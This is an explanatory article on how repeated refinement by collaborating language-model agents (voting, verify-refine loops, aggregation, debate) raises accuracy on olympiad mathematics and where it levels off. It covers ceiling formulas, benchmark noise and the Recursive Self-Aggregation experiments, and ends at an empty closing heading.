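# Repeated refinement by collaborating language-model agents on olympiad mathematics: how accuracy grows with test-time compute and where it levels off

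## How refinement rounds work and how their accuracy is measured

In repeated refinement, copies of a language model work on one problem over many rounds. Several copies write solutions, others check them, and the next round starts from those solutions and checks. The model itself does not change, but each round adds to the test-time compute, which is the computation used to answer a question after training has ended. Researchers usually count it in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Most studies of repeated refinement use contest mathematics, up to the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the world championship for school students. These problems are hard but short to state, and other people can check the solutions.

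A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working at length before it answers. The practice grew out of chain-of-thought prompting, which *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) illustrates with a question about cars in a car park. The model first writes that there are 3 cars already, that 2 more arrive and that 3 + 2 = 5, and only then answers 5. The working on an olympiad problem is far longer, and *TMAS* (Wu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) allowed up to 128,000 tokens for a single response. The model writes one token at a time and picks each partly by chance, so two runs on the same problem can take different routes, and one may succeed where the other fails.

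Extra computation can go into more runs side by side, which Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025) call parallel scaling in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, or into further work on what earlier runs produced, which they call sequential scaling. Parallel attempts cover more approaches, but none can build on a good idea from another. Sequential work can correct an error, but it can also keep refining an approach that won't solve the problem. Refinement loops combine the two. Round 0 is a set of attempts made from the problem alone, and each later round produces new attempts from earlier ones. A loop's width is the number of attempts in a round, and its depth is the number of rounds.

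Refinement rounds use extra compute because a single run often falls short. Dang, Agarwal and colleagues wrote in *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (February 2026) that the publicly available models of the time could not reliably solve difficult problems in a single call. But more tokens do not guarantee more correct answers. Balachandran, Chen and colleagues found in *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) that two models were within 3 points of each other in accuracy on a 2025 American contest, although one used at least five times as many tokens.

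### A loop with two solvers and one verifier

How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by at least one of 2, 3 and 5? There are 50 multiples of 2, 33 of 3 and 20 of 5, which makes 103. That total counts some numbers more than once, so we subtract the 16 multiples of 6, the 10 multiples of 10 and the 6 multiples of 15. This removes the 3 multiples of 30 completely, so we add them back. The answer is 103 − 32 + 3 = 74.

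In this invented example, a small loop of three agents works on this problem. An agent is a call to a language model in one fixed role. Two of the agents are solvers, and the third is a verifier, which judges attempts. All three use the same model, called the backbone model.

- Round 0. Solver A subtracts 32 but forgets to add back the multiples of 30, and gets 71. Solver B overlooks the multiples of 15, subtracts only 26, adds 3 and gets 80. The verifier rejects A's attempt and names the missing step. It passes B's attempt, wrongly.
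- Round 1. Each solver receives the problem, both attempts and both reports. Solver A adds the missing 3 and gets 74. Solver B has a clean report and repeats 80. The verifier passes both.
- Round 2. The solvers now have two approved attempts with different answers. Solver B's new attempt compares them line by line, restores the multiples of 15 and arrives at 74. Solver A gives 74 again.

The share of correct attempts has gone from none to half to all. A vote over the first two attempts could not have produced 74, since neither contained it. But the run could easily have ended on a wrong answer. After round 0, only the attempt that ended in 80 had a clean report, and solver A might have copied it. Both solvers and the verifier would then have agreed on 80, and nothing inside the loop would have revealed the error.

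This loop has a width of two and a depth of three, counting round 0. It makes six solver calls and four verifier calls, compared with one call for a single attempt. Research systems are much larger. Wu and colleagues run twenty rounds, counting round 0, with eight attempts per round and eight checks of each attempt. This takes 1,440 solver and verifier calls per problem, not counting the agents that summarise the reports and keep shared notes.

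### Voting, refining, aggregating and debating

In majority voting, a model makes several independent attempts at a question, and the most common final answer is returned. Wang and colleagues introduced the method for language models in 2022 under the name self-consistency. With 40 attempts per question, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a correct answer that appears in only 30% of attempts can still win if the wrong answers are scattered. But if one wrong answer appears in 40% of attempts, adding more attempts makes it more certain that the wrong answer will win.

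In a verify-refine loop, a verifier criticises an attempt and a solver then rewrites it. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) described an early version in which a single model wrote the draft, the feedback and the revision, for up to four iterations. It brought large gains on tasks such as rewriting dialogue but almost none in mathematics, where GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%. The problem was the feedback, as ChatGPT reported that everything looked good for 94% of the mathematics answers. When an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong, the gain rose above 5 percentage points.

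In aggregation, a model reads several attempts at a problem and tries to write one better solution. Voting uses only the final answers, whereas a model that reads the attempts can take a useful step from one that reaches a wrong answer. Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) applied aggregation to factual questions in *Answering Questions by Meta-Reasoning over Multiple Chains of Thought*. Their method beat voting over the same five attempts on all seven question sets, by 0.6 to 5.7 points. Venkatraman and colleagues repeat aggregation over successive rounds, and note that aggregating a single attempt is self-refinement.

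In debate, each agent sees the others' answers and updates its own, repeating this until the agents agree or reach a set number of rounds. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, used three copies of ChatGPT and two rounds. Debate scored 85% on grade-school problems and voting scored 81%, each with an error margin of more than 3 points. Debate also cost more to run.

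### The tests and their markers

Most of the tests ask only for a final answer. Answers on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) are whole numbers from 0 to 999, which a program can compare directly. The Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) also has short-answer problems. A year's AIME set and the usual HMMT set each have 30 problems. Researchers get both sets largely from *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on newly held competitions so that the problems cannot have been in the training data.

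IMO-AnswerBench is larger and harder. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) assembled 400 olympiad problems with short answers, 100 each from algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. They altered the problems so that a memorised solution would not help. In one American team-selection problem, for example, they replaced a general *n* with a specific number and added an irrelevant function. Answers can be sets or formulas, and a language model checks them against the correct answers because the same answer can be written in different ways, such as "all real numbers except −4" or a pair of intervals. The model disagreed with human markers on 9 of 800 solutions.

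Running a large loop on all 400 problems takes a lot of compute, so Wu and colleagues did most of their work on a subset of 50. They ran a small model, Qwen3-4B, eight times on every problem and chose the 50 from those it solved at most once. Scores on the subset are therefore much lower and can't be compared with scores on the full benchmark. Qwen3-30B, a larger model in the same family, averages 64.9% on the full benchmark but only around 10% on the subset before any refinement.

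A correct final answer can rest on a faulty argument or a lucky guess. IMO-ProofBench, also from Luong and colleagues, uses written proofs instead, each scored from 0 to 7 points. It has a Basic and an Advanced set of 30 problems each. The Advanced set contains 18 new problems, 6 reworked from the 2024 IMO, and 6 from the 2025 United States olympiad. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.2% on IMO-AnswerBench and 17.6% of the available points on the Advanced proofs. Some of that gap must come from harder problems, since the two tests use different ones. At the IMO itself, human markers also grade written proofs, with six problems worth 7 points each, for a total of 42.

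Experts take a long time to mark proofs, so Luong and colleagues also built an automatic grader, a language model that receives each proof with a reference solution and marking guidelines. Across 14 models, its average scores on the Advanced set correlated closely with those of human experts (0.93). It was less reliable on individual proofs, where it sometimes missed high-level logical errors or penalized correct but unusual arguments. Without a reference solution, the best model they tested sorted only 54% of 1,000 graded proofs into the correct one of four categories. A verifier inside a refinement loop is in a similar position because it also has no reference solution.

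Even when automatic and human scores correlate highly, the automatic score for a particular system can be far off. Human experts gave one verify-refine pipeline running on Gemini 2.5 Pro 24.8% of the Advanced points, while the automatic grader gave it 44.3% in the comparison by Dang and colleagues. For their own pipeline, Dang and colleagues found that expert and automatic scores agreed well. An automatic score for a refinement loop is still weaker evidence than a human one, because a loop that rewrites proofs until a model approves them may produce flawed proofs that other models also approve.

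The strongest models of 2026 solve whole olympiads. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reported the first perfect score in July. Most of the detailed accuracy curves therefore come from smaller open models, which still have room to improve on these tests.

### Pass rates and plateaus

Suppose a model makes four attempts at each of three problems. It gets four right on an easy problem, one right on a middling problem and none right on a hard one. Its pass@1, the average share of single attempts that are correct, is (4/4 + 1/4 + 0/4) / 3, or 42%. In general, with *c* correct attempts out of *n* on each problem *i* in a set of *P* problems,

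$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\frac{c_i}{n_i}.$$

Its pass@4 is 67%, because two of the three problems have at least one correct attempt among four. Pass@N is the share of problems for which at least one of N attempts is correct. A perfect judge choosing among the attempts would reach this score, so Balachandran and colleagues use it as an upper bound. Majority voting on the same attempts would score 33% if two of the wrong answers to the middling problem agreed with each other. Much of the work on refinement is an attempt to raise pass@1 towards pass@N, or past it by solving problems on which every first attempt failed.

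A plateau is the part of an accuracy curve where further rounds bring no gain distinguishable from noise. PaCoRe, an aggregation method that Wu and colleagues ran, gives a clear example. With Qwen3-30B on the 50 hard problems, its pass@1 was 11.6% in round 0, 26.6% in round 1 and 29.3% in round 3. It then stayed between 29.2% and 30.7% through round 19, so sixteen more rounds added only about one point. A method's ceiling is the accuracy it would approach if the rounds went on without limit. A plateau is evidence about the ceiling but does not prove where it lies, since accuracy can level off and then rise again.

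### Noise in small tests

With 50 problems, luck matters a good deal. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the score that an unlimited supply of similar problems would give. For a model that makes one attempt at each of *N* problems and has accuracy *p*, it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

At 40% accuracy on 50 problems, the standard error is 6.9 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 54%. At the same accuracy, the standard error is 8.9 points on 30 problems and 2.4 points on all 400 problems of IMO-AnswerBench. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error and the number of questions beside every score.

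Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the noise into a part that comes from the model's varying answers to a fixed problem and a part that comes from the choice of problems. Averaging over more attempts per problem shrinks only the first part. If the model either always or never solves each of the 50 problems, the full 6.9-point error comes from the choice of problems, and more attempts will not reduce it. If the model instead has a 40% chance of solving every problem, eight attempts at each reduce the error to 2.4 points. Hard olympiad sets are probably closer to the first case, because they contain many problems that a given model hardly ever solves.

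Wang points out that a curve tracking a model through training uses the same problems at every point, so it can look smooth and still be several percentage points away from where a different set of 50 problems would have put it. The same applies to a curve tracking a loop through its rounds. The flat stretch in the PaCoRe example is therefore good evidence that the method stopped improving on those problems, but much weaker evidence that it levels off near 30% on olympiad problems of that difficulty in general.

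Comparisons between methods are more reliable, provided that the methods face the same problems. Suppose one method solves 20 of 50 problems and another solves 24. If these were separate sets of problems, the 8-point difference would have a standard error of 9.9 points and would be weak evidence that one method is better. If both methods faced the same 50 problems, and the second solved the same 20 plus 4 more, the standard error would fall to 3.8 points. Even then, the result would depend on only four problems. If each were equally likely to favor either method, all four would favor the same one an eighth of the time. Wang gives a real example using HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions. For two models near 50% accuracy, a difference must reach 11 points to pass the usual threshold of significance if the analysis ignores that both models answered the same questions. Accounting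 for this lowers the requirement to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

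## Mathematical models that predict a ceiling

Estimates of a ceiling come from models of how one round changes accuracy, because no experiment can run a loop forever. In the simplest models, each round fixes some wrong answers and spoils some correct ones. Suppose each round fixes 10% of the wrong answers and spoils 10% of the correct ones. If 30 of 100 answers are correct at the start, the first round fixes 7 of the 70 wrong answers and spoils 3 of the 30 correct ones, which leaves 34 correct. The gains shrink with each round. Once 50 answers are correct, each round fixes 5 and spoils 5, so accuracy stays at 50%.

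### A ceiling from two rates

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, worked this out for a model that repeatedly revises its own last answer. They use two probabilities. The confidence level, CL, is the probability that a correct answer is still correct after a round. The critique score, CS, is the probability that a round turns a wrong answer into a correct one. In the example above, CL is 0.9 and CS is 0.1. The accuracy after round *t* is

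$$\text{Acc}_t = CL\cdot\text{Acc}_{t-1} + CS\,(1-\text{Acc}_{t-1}).$$

The ceiling, which they call Upp, is the accuracy that a round leaves unchanged. Putting Upp in place of both accuracies and solving gives

$$\text{Upp} = \frac{CS}{1-CL+CS}.$$

Subtracting Upp from both sides of the first equation shows that every round multiplies the distance to the ceiling by the same factor, α = CL − CS. After *t* rounds, therefore,

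$$\text{Acc}_t = \text{Upp} - \alpha^t(\text{Upp}-\text{Acc}_0).$$

In the example, the ceiling Upp is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 and α is 0.8. Accuracy starts 20 points below the ceiling. The gap falls to 16 points after one round, 6.6 after five and 2.1 after ten, so accuracy is about 43% after five rounds and 48% after ten.

The ceiling depends only on the ratio of the repair rate to the damage rate. Halving the damage rate to 5% raises the ceiling from 50% to 67%. Doubling the repair rate to 20% raises it by the same amount, and accuracy approaches the new ceiling in fewer rounds. If both rates drop to 1%, the ceiling is still 50%, but α rises to 0.98 and ten rounds lift accuracy only from 30% to 34%. Accuracy that barely changes between rounds can therefore still be far below the ceiling.

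The starting accuracy does not appear in the formula for Upp, so the ceiling is the same whether the first attempts are good or bad. A loop that starts above its ceiling gets worse. With 80 of 100 answers correct, the example loop spoils 8 and repairs only 2. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, expresses the same condition as a break-even rule, in which a round helps only if the repair rate exceeds the damage rate multiplied by *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the accuracy before the round. The multiplier is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) points out that this is a particular problem for reasoning models that already answer most questions correctly. In Reitich's example, GPT-4 had only 9 wrong answers to repair on 200 grade-school problems, and one round of self-correction reduced its correct answers from 191 to 183. These totals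 don't determine the two rates, because GPT-4 could have repaired none and spoiled 8, or repaired all 9 and spoiled 17.

With a perfect verifier, the loop never changes a correct answer, so CL is 1. The formula becomes

$$\text{Acc}_t = 1-(1-CS)^t(1-\text{Acc}_0),$$

which approaches 100% as long as CS is above zero. With CS at 0.1 and a start of 30%, accuracy is 76% after ten rounds and 91% after twenty. But the solver must have some chance of repairing every problem. If it can never solve a fifth of them, accuracy cannot pass 80%, even with a perfect verifier. Knowing that an answer is wrong can also be of limited use. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), five models learned whether their answers to multiple-choice questions were correct before revising them. This raised accuracy by only 1.1 to 7.4 points compared with unaided reflection.

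### Tests on easier problems

Yang and colleagues tested the formula on eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama3-8B, and eight datasets. They estimated CL and CS from a single round and used them to draw the predicted curve. They then ran five rounds, each time just asking the model the question again. The measured curves stayed close to the predicted ones and never went above the predicted ceiling. They also replaced Llama3-8B's first answers so that its starting accuracy ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points. It ended at the same accuracy each time.

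None of the datasets contains olympiad problems. The math problems came from GSM8K, a grade-school set, and the other datasets covered programming, instruction following, general knowledge and common sense. Five rounds are also a weak test of a ceiling. When α is low, nearly all of the change in accuracy happens in the first round, which was used to estimate the two rates, so the later rounds only confirm that the curve stays flat. When α is high, accuracy is still far from the ceiling after five rounds. The authors leave multi-step reasoning and outside feedback to future work.

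The formula also needs CL and CS to stay the same from round to round. Yang and colleagues found them nearly constant for Llama3-8B, but they can differ greatly between settings. Reitich had one model solve 500 arithmetic problems again after reading another model's worked solutions. Llama 3.2's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4% after it read Mistral's solutions, because it corrected 32 answers and changed 114 from right to wrong. With the roles reversed, Mistral's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%, as it corrected 263 answers and changed 10 from right to wrong. The rates depend on the combination of model, instructions, input and problems, so values measured for a model in one loop can't be reused in a different one.

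A better model also does not always have a higher CS. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that two weaker models repaired their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one. It suggests that the stronger model had already dealt with the shallow errors, leaving deeper ones. The repair rate can similarly fall within a single loop as the easy repairs run out.

### Problems of different difficulty

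Suppose that half of the problems in a set are quick and half are slow. On the quick ones, each round repairs 40% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of correct ones. On the slow ones, it repairs 4% and spoils 1%. Both halves start at 10% accuracy and have a ceiling of 80%. Over the whole set, the first round has a repair rate of 22% and a damage rate of 5.5%. If only these two rates are used, the formula predicts the ceiling correctly but gives the wrong accuracy for the later rounds before it.

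| Round | Quick problems | Slow problems | Whole set | Formula with first-round rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 45% | 14% | 29% | 29% |
| 5 | 78% | 26% | 52% | 66% |
| 10 | 80% | 38% | 59% | 77% |
| 20 | 80% | 55% | 67% | 80% |

After a few rounds, most of the remaining wrong answers are on slow problems, so the repair rate for the whole set drops. Accuracy therefore rises steeply at first and then slowly for many rounds. Between rounds 10 and 20 it gains less than a point per round. In a small test, this could easily look like a plateau, even though accuracy is still almost 13 points below its ceiling. If the two halves also had different ceilings, a ceiling estimated from the first-round rates could also be wrong.

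Real contest problems differ in this way. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) treats refinement as a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its present state. The states are "correct" and "incorrect", and each problem has its own fixed probabilities of moving between them. In the long run, the share of time spent in the correct state is the repair probability divided by the sum of the repair and damage probabilities. This is the formula for Upp, applied to one problem at a time.

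The experiment ran the loop on an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model and the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025. In each of 80 rounds, the model checked its last solution and then rewrote it, with 64 such chains per problem. Average accuracy rose from 82.8% to 89.3% on the 2024 problems and from 74.4% to 83.4% on the 2025 ones. A majority vote over 128 separate attempts had failed on nine of the 60 problems. Two of these, both from 2024, quickly levelled off at a high accuracy, one of them rising from 18% to 80%. Two from 2025 also levelled off quickly, but with a large share of answers still wrong. A problem about a pentagon rose very slowly from 0% to 25%, and the other four stayed between 0% and about 6%. Average accuracy on the hard problems was still rising slowly after 80 rounds.

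A vote over the last ten rounds of all the chains solved five of the nine problems. When a problem's ceiling is above 50%, voting over enough chains will find the correct answer. This is what Liu and colleagues mean by writing that convergence is guaranteed if improvement is even slightly more likely than degradation. A single chain still ends up wrong some of the time. The vote can also succeed below 50% if the wrong answers are scattered, as they were on the pentagon problem. The comparison with 128 separate attempts is uneven, since 64 chains of 80 rounds take more than 10,000 calls per problem. It shows that the loop can reach answers that single attempts rarely or never found, but not whether the loop is the best use of that much compute.

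The Markov chain model treats all wrong answers to a problem alike, but a solution with one slip is easier to repair than one built on a false idea. Two rounds of partial progress may also make the next repair more likely even though the answer is still wrong. The model also leaves out memory. This is a reasonable simplification for verify-refine loops, where the solver receives only the last solution and a report on it, but not for loops that keep shared notes. Wu and colleagues describe a problem about tiling a 2 × 4 board on which their system got none of eight attempts right in round 1, one in round 5, four in round 10 and seven in round 11. The notes had recorded a correction from the one successful attempt, and later attempts used it. The repair rate therefore rose during the run, whereas a version without the notes had no correct attempts in any of the rounds they list.

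A loop's stopping rule can also set its ceiling. Liu and colleagues compared their loop with an olympiad pipeline by Yichen Huang and Lin Yang, which accepts a solution after it passes five checks in a row and gives up after ten failures in a row. With the same small model, the pipeline solved two of the nine hard problems. Once it accepts a wrong solution, it can no longer repair it. Suppose each check passes a wrong solution with probability 0.6. The probability that a wrong solution passes all five checks is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If the solver repairs a wrong solution less than 8% of the time, the pipeline is more likely to accept the error than to fix it. Liu and colleagues proved that, in this case, a run that starts from a wrong solution has at most a 50% chance of ending on a correct one. The proof leaves out the ten-failure rule and treats the five checks as independent.

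### Two published curves

The formula can help describe a measured curve even when the two rates are unknown. Wu and colleagues published accuracies for all twenty rounds on their 50 hard olympiad problems. They did not fit the formula, so the fits here are only illustrative. Their verify-refine loop, running on the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, rose from 8.2% to 31.1%. With a ceiling of 34% and an α of 0.89, the formula comes within 1.6 percentage points of every measurement. It comes within 2.4 points of every measurement on the PaCoRe curve with a ceiling of 30% and an α of 0.25.

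On this reading, verify-refine is slow but has the higher ceiling, while PaCoRe reaches a lower one almost at once. The PaCoRe ceiling is fairly secure for these 50 problems, since the curve stays at it for more than fifteen rounds. The verify-refine ceiling is a fragile extrapolation, because a ceiling of 38% with an α of 0.92 also stays within 1.6 points of every measurement. Using only the early rounds would have been worse. Three equally spaced points are enough to fix the curve. Rounds 1, 3 and 5 give a ceiling of 23%, which verify-refine passed in round 8, and rounds 0, 2 and 4 give 27%, which it passed in round 12. Such underestimates are expected if the problems are a mixture of quick and slow ones.

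The fitted numbers are also weak evidence about what happens to individual answers. Taken literally, the PaCoRe fit means that in every round more than half of the correct attempts become wrong and 22.5% of the wrong ones become correct. But the same flat line at 30% would appear if the method always solved 15 of the 50 problems and never solved the other 35. Researchers would have to publish results for each problem in each round to distinguish these cases. PaCoRe also fits the model's assumptions poorly, because each new attempt draws on eight earlier ones.

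### What voting and pass@N approach

Majority voting has a different limit, because with enough independent attempts it settles on whichever answer the model gives most often. If 30% of attempts are correct, 40% share one wrong answer and the rest are scattered, a vote over 100 attempts has only about an 11% chance of being correct, and a vote over 1,000 is almost certain to be wrong. If instead 40% are correct and 30% share one wrong answer, the vote over 100 attempts is correct about 89% of the time. The accuracy of voting on a whole test therefore approaches the share of problems on which the correct answer is the most common one.

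Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, proved a version of the favorable case. If the correct answer is the most probable one, the chance that the vote selects it approaches 100% as voters are added, even if that answer gets much less than half of the votes. The theorem's estimate of how many voters this takes is conservative. With four possible answers and a lead of 10 percentage points, it gives no guarantee below 400 voters. The theorem assumes that voters act independently and that all have the same probability of choosing each answer.

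Pass@N has no such trap. If each attempt at a problem has a probability *p* of being correct, at least one of *N* attempts is correct with probability

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, ten attempts give a 97% chance of at least one correct solution. If the chance per attempt is 1%, a hundred attempts give 63%. As N grows, pass@N rises towards the share of problems that the model has any chance of solving, but accuracy would match pass@N only if a perfect judge chose among the attempts.

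In *Scaling over Scaling*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use this expression for both parallel attempts and successive rounds of rethinking. They multiply it by a maximum accuracy, *F*, and calculate when another attempt would add less than a chosen amount. If *F* is 80%, *p* is 30% and the chosen amount is one percentage point, this happens after nine attempts. The method estimates when a plateau begins, but not its height, *F*, which they suggest finding by running the language model with a very large budget and seeing where accuracy levels off. For successive rounds, the formula also assumes that a correct answer stays correct (CL = 1), which is hard to justify when nothing in the loop can verify answers.

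### Debate without drift

Accuracy moves towards a ceiling in the Yang model, but in Choi and colleagues' model of debate it stays the same on average. They represent an agent's belief as an urn of colored balls, with one color for each possible answer. The agent draws an answer according to the mix of colors, then sees every agent's answer, including its own, and adds a ball of the matching color for each.

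Suppose five identical agents each start with 3 balls for the correct answer and 7 for wrong ones, so each has a 30% chance of answering correctly. On average, 1.5 of the five answers are correct. After each agent adds one ball for every answer, the expected share of correct balls is (3 + 1.5)/(10 + 5), which is still 30%. The actual share rises to 53% if all five answers are correct and falls to 20% if none are. In this model, belief in the correct answer is therefore a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. Individual debates drift towards or away from the truth by chance, but the expected average accuracy over many debates is the same after ten rounds as before the first.

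The proof requires an agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents whose answers it sees. This holds when all agents are identical and see each other's answers. It also holds for an agent that sees only its own answer, so the model predicts no benefit from self-refinement either. Under this model, any advantage over a single attempt comes from voting over the first answers.

Experiments partly support the martingale model. Choi and colleagues ran five copies of two small models on seven tests, with up to five rounds of debate. On average, voting over the first answers scored 76.9% with Qwen2.5-7B and the best form of debate scored 73.8%, compared with 72.4% and 69.9% with Llama3.1-8B. The average accuracy of the individual Qwen agents was nearly flat on several tests, moving from 79.0% to 78.7% on one about completing everyday descriptions. But it fell from 77.4% to 72.9% on GSM8K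 and from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic, declines that a martingale would not produce on average.

These results conflict with the small advantage for debate that Du and colleagues found in 2023. The conflict may come partly from how researchers extract the final answer from a response. When Choi and colleagues tested Qwen on GSM8K using the extraction method of Du and colleagues, debate scored 75.3% and voting scored 67.0%. When they instead told agents to state the answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and voting scored 94.0%.

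To bias debate toward correct answers, Choi and colleagues locked each correct answer once an agent gave it. After five rounds, this raised Qwen's average accuracy from 70.8% to 82.9%, well above voting. Locking requires the answer key, so they also tried two methods that don't. In one, agents kept an answer that matched the majority, and in the other, they sometimes copied the majority answer. Both methods beat ordinary debate, but neither beat a simple vote on average.

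The urn model's main weakness for olympiad mathematics is that each answer adds one ball, regardless of its reasoning. Correct solutions may persuade other agents more often than flawed ones, in which case belief in the correct answer will tend to rise. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves this upward drift for agents that give more weight to confident answers, provided that confidence correlates with correctness. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds each agent's own critique of the discussion to the model and gets an upward drift when training makes those critiques favor the correct answer. Hu and colleagues (2025) instead treat debate as inference about hidden concepts. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses this theory alongside the martingale result and notes that the theory gives conditions under which debate beats voting.

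Which description applies depends partly on the language model. In *When Debate Helps* (2026), debate between copies of Qwen2.5-3B gained little over voting, much as the urn model predicts. Under the same rules, debate with the newer Qwen3-4B kept an advantage over voting across rounds. The martingale is therefore best used as a baseline for what happens when agents only count each other's answers. Choi and colleagues tested no olympiad problems and limited each response to 512 tokens, so their experiments cannot show whether agents that exchange long written solutions would stay at that baseline.

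## Experiments that vary width and depth

Average accuracy can rise well above its starting point when a model reads full solutions instead of only final answers. Venkatraman and colleagues showed this with Recursive Self-Aggregation (RSA), in which a model repeatedly combines its own earlier attempts. RSA has separate settings for width and depth, so they could vary one while holding the other fixed.

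### How Recursive Self-Aggregation works

In RSA, N is the number of attempts in each round, K is the number of earlier attempts that the model reads before it writes a new one, and T is the number of rounds, counting round 0.

1. The model writes N attempts from the problem alone.
2. A program draws N random subsets of these attempts, each with K members. An attempt may end up in several subsets or in none.
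3. For each subset, the model receives the problem and the K attempts and writes one new solution. The N new solutions replace the old ones.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until there have been T sets of attempts.
5. The program picks one attempt at random from the last set and returns it.

RSA has no verifier, so an error disappears only if the model leaves it out when it writes a new solution. One example in the study asks for the sum of the divisors of 9! that end in 1. All four attempts the model received ruled out multiples of 5, but only the fourth also ruled out even numbers. The new solution used that observation, which left ten products of 3s and 7s to check, and added a table listing them. The divisors ending in 1 are 1, 21 and 81, so the answer is 103.

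### Results on AIME and HMMT

The main experiments used Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a model with 4 billion parameters, and set N to 16, K to 4 and T to 10. That makes 160 solver calls per problem. The scores are averages over four runs.

| Method | Solver calls per problem | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 1 | 43.9% | 27.2% |
| Attempts that the model itself judges correct | 160, plus checks | 48.2% | 32.8% |
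| Self-refinement | 10 | 53.3% | 39.2% |
| One aggregation of four attempts | 5 | 56.5% | 36.2% |
| Majority voting | 160 | 68.3% | 35.0% |
| RSA | 160 | 73.2% | 47.6% |

Only majority voting and the self-judging method used as many solver calls as RSA. Self-refinement used a sixteenth as many, so RSA's 20-point lead over it on AIME does not show that RSA makes better use of compute. A fairer comparison would run sixteen chains of refinement and vote over their answers. Even at 160 calls each, RSA and voting use different amounts of compute, because every RSA call after round 0 also includes four earlier solutions in its input. With responses limited to 8,192 tokens, these solutions can add almost 33,000 input tokens per call.

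Voting raised accuracy by 24 points on AIME but only 8 on HMMT, where ten steps of self-refinement scored higher than voting. RSA improved on a single attempt by more than 20 points on both tests. Venkatraman and colleagues also found gains with four other open models, including three with long reasoning phases and one with 30 billion parameters.

### Changing K, N and T

With N fixed at 16, the largest gain came from raising K from 1 to 2, which lets the model compare two earlier attempts rather than revise one at a time, as it does in self-refinement. Gains shrank beyond K = 3 on most of the tests. Venkatraman and colleagues suggest the model may not be able to use very long prompts effectively.

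More depth kept helping on both mathematics tests through all ten rounds. More width helped at first, but in a comparison of populations of 4, 8, 16 and 32, accuracy on AIME dropped slightly when the population became very large. Venkatraman and colleagues attribute this to slow mixing, meaning that a good solution needs more rounds to spread through a large population. The drop could also be noise, since the test has only 30 problems.

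They measured variety on AIME by converting each solution into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and averaging the distances between these lists. Variety rose sharply after the first aggregation and then fell steadily. After ten rounds, it was lower for larger K, and lower for a population of 4 than for 16. They therefore recommend increasing K or T along with the population size N. If neither can increase, a smaller population may do better than a large one that has too few rounds to mix.

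Other tasks can favor a different balance. *OProver* (2026) studied formal theorem proving, where a program checks each proof. It divided a fixed budget between refinement rounds and independent samples, and the best split depended on how often a single chain of refinements succeeded on each benchmark.

### Why pass@1 climbs towards pass@N

The central finding of the RSA experiments is that pass@1 rose towards pass@N over successive rounds on AIME and HMMT, while pass@N stayed roughly constant. Pass@N is calculated here from the N attempts in a single round. Aggregation spread correct solutions through the population but did little to increase the number of problems with at least one correct solution. A larger N gave a higher pass@N from the start, and therefore a higher ceiling for pass@1, but pass@1 took more rounds to approach it.

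The earlier example, with a small population of four attempts at each of three problems, shows how this can happen. The model got four right on the easy problem, one on the middling problem and none on the hard one, so pass@1 was 42% and pass@4 was 67%. Suppose a new solution is correct if at least one of the attempts behind it is correct, and wrong otherwise.

With K = 2, three of the six possible pairs of attempts at the middling problem contain the correct attempt, so each new attempt has a 50% chance of being correct. Expected pass@1 over the three problems rises to 50% after one round and 58% after two. With K = 3, three quarters of the subsets contain the correct attempt, and expected pass@1 reaches 66% after two rounds. It cannot exceed 67%, because all the attempts at the hard problem are wrong.

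With K = 1, each new attempt inherits the result of one old attempt, so expected pass@1 stays at 42%. Pass@1 is then a martingale, as in the urn model of debate. Real models can sometimes repair an error while revising a single attempt, but the example suggests why going from K = 1 to K = 2 matters so much. A lone correct attempt can also disappear if all four sampled sets miss it, which happens in 1 run out of 16 with K = 2 and 1 out of 256 with K = 3.

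The hard problem requires a larger population of attempts. If each attempt has a 5% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct is 19% with four attempts, 56% with 16, and 81% with 32. But a single correct attempt takes longer to spread through a larger population. With subsets of K = 4 attempts, it appears in a quarter of the subsets on average when the population size N is 16, and in an eighth when N is 32. After two rounds, the expected share of correct attempts is 68% in the smaller population and 41% in the larger one.

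### How well a model uses the attempts it reads

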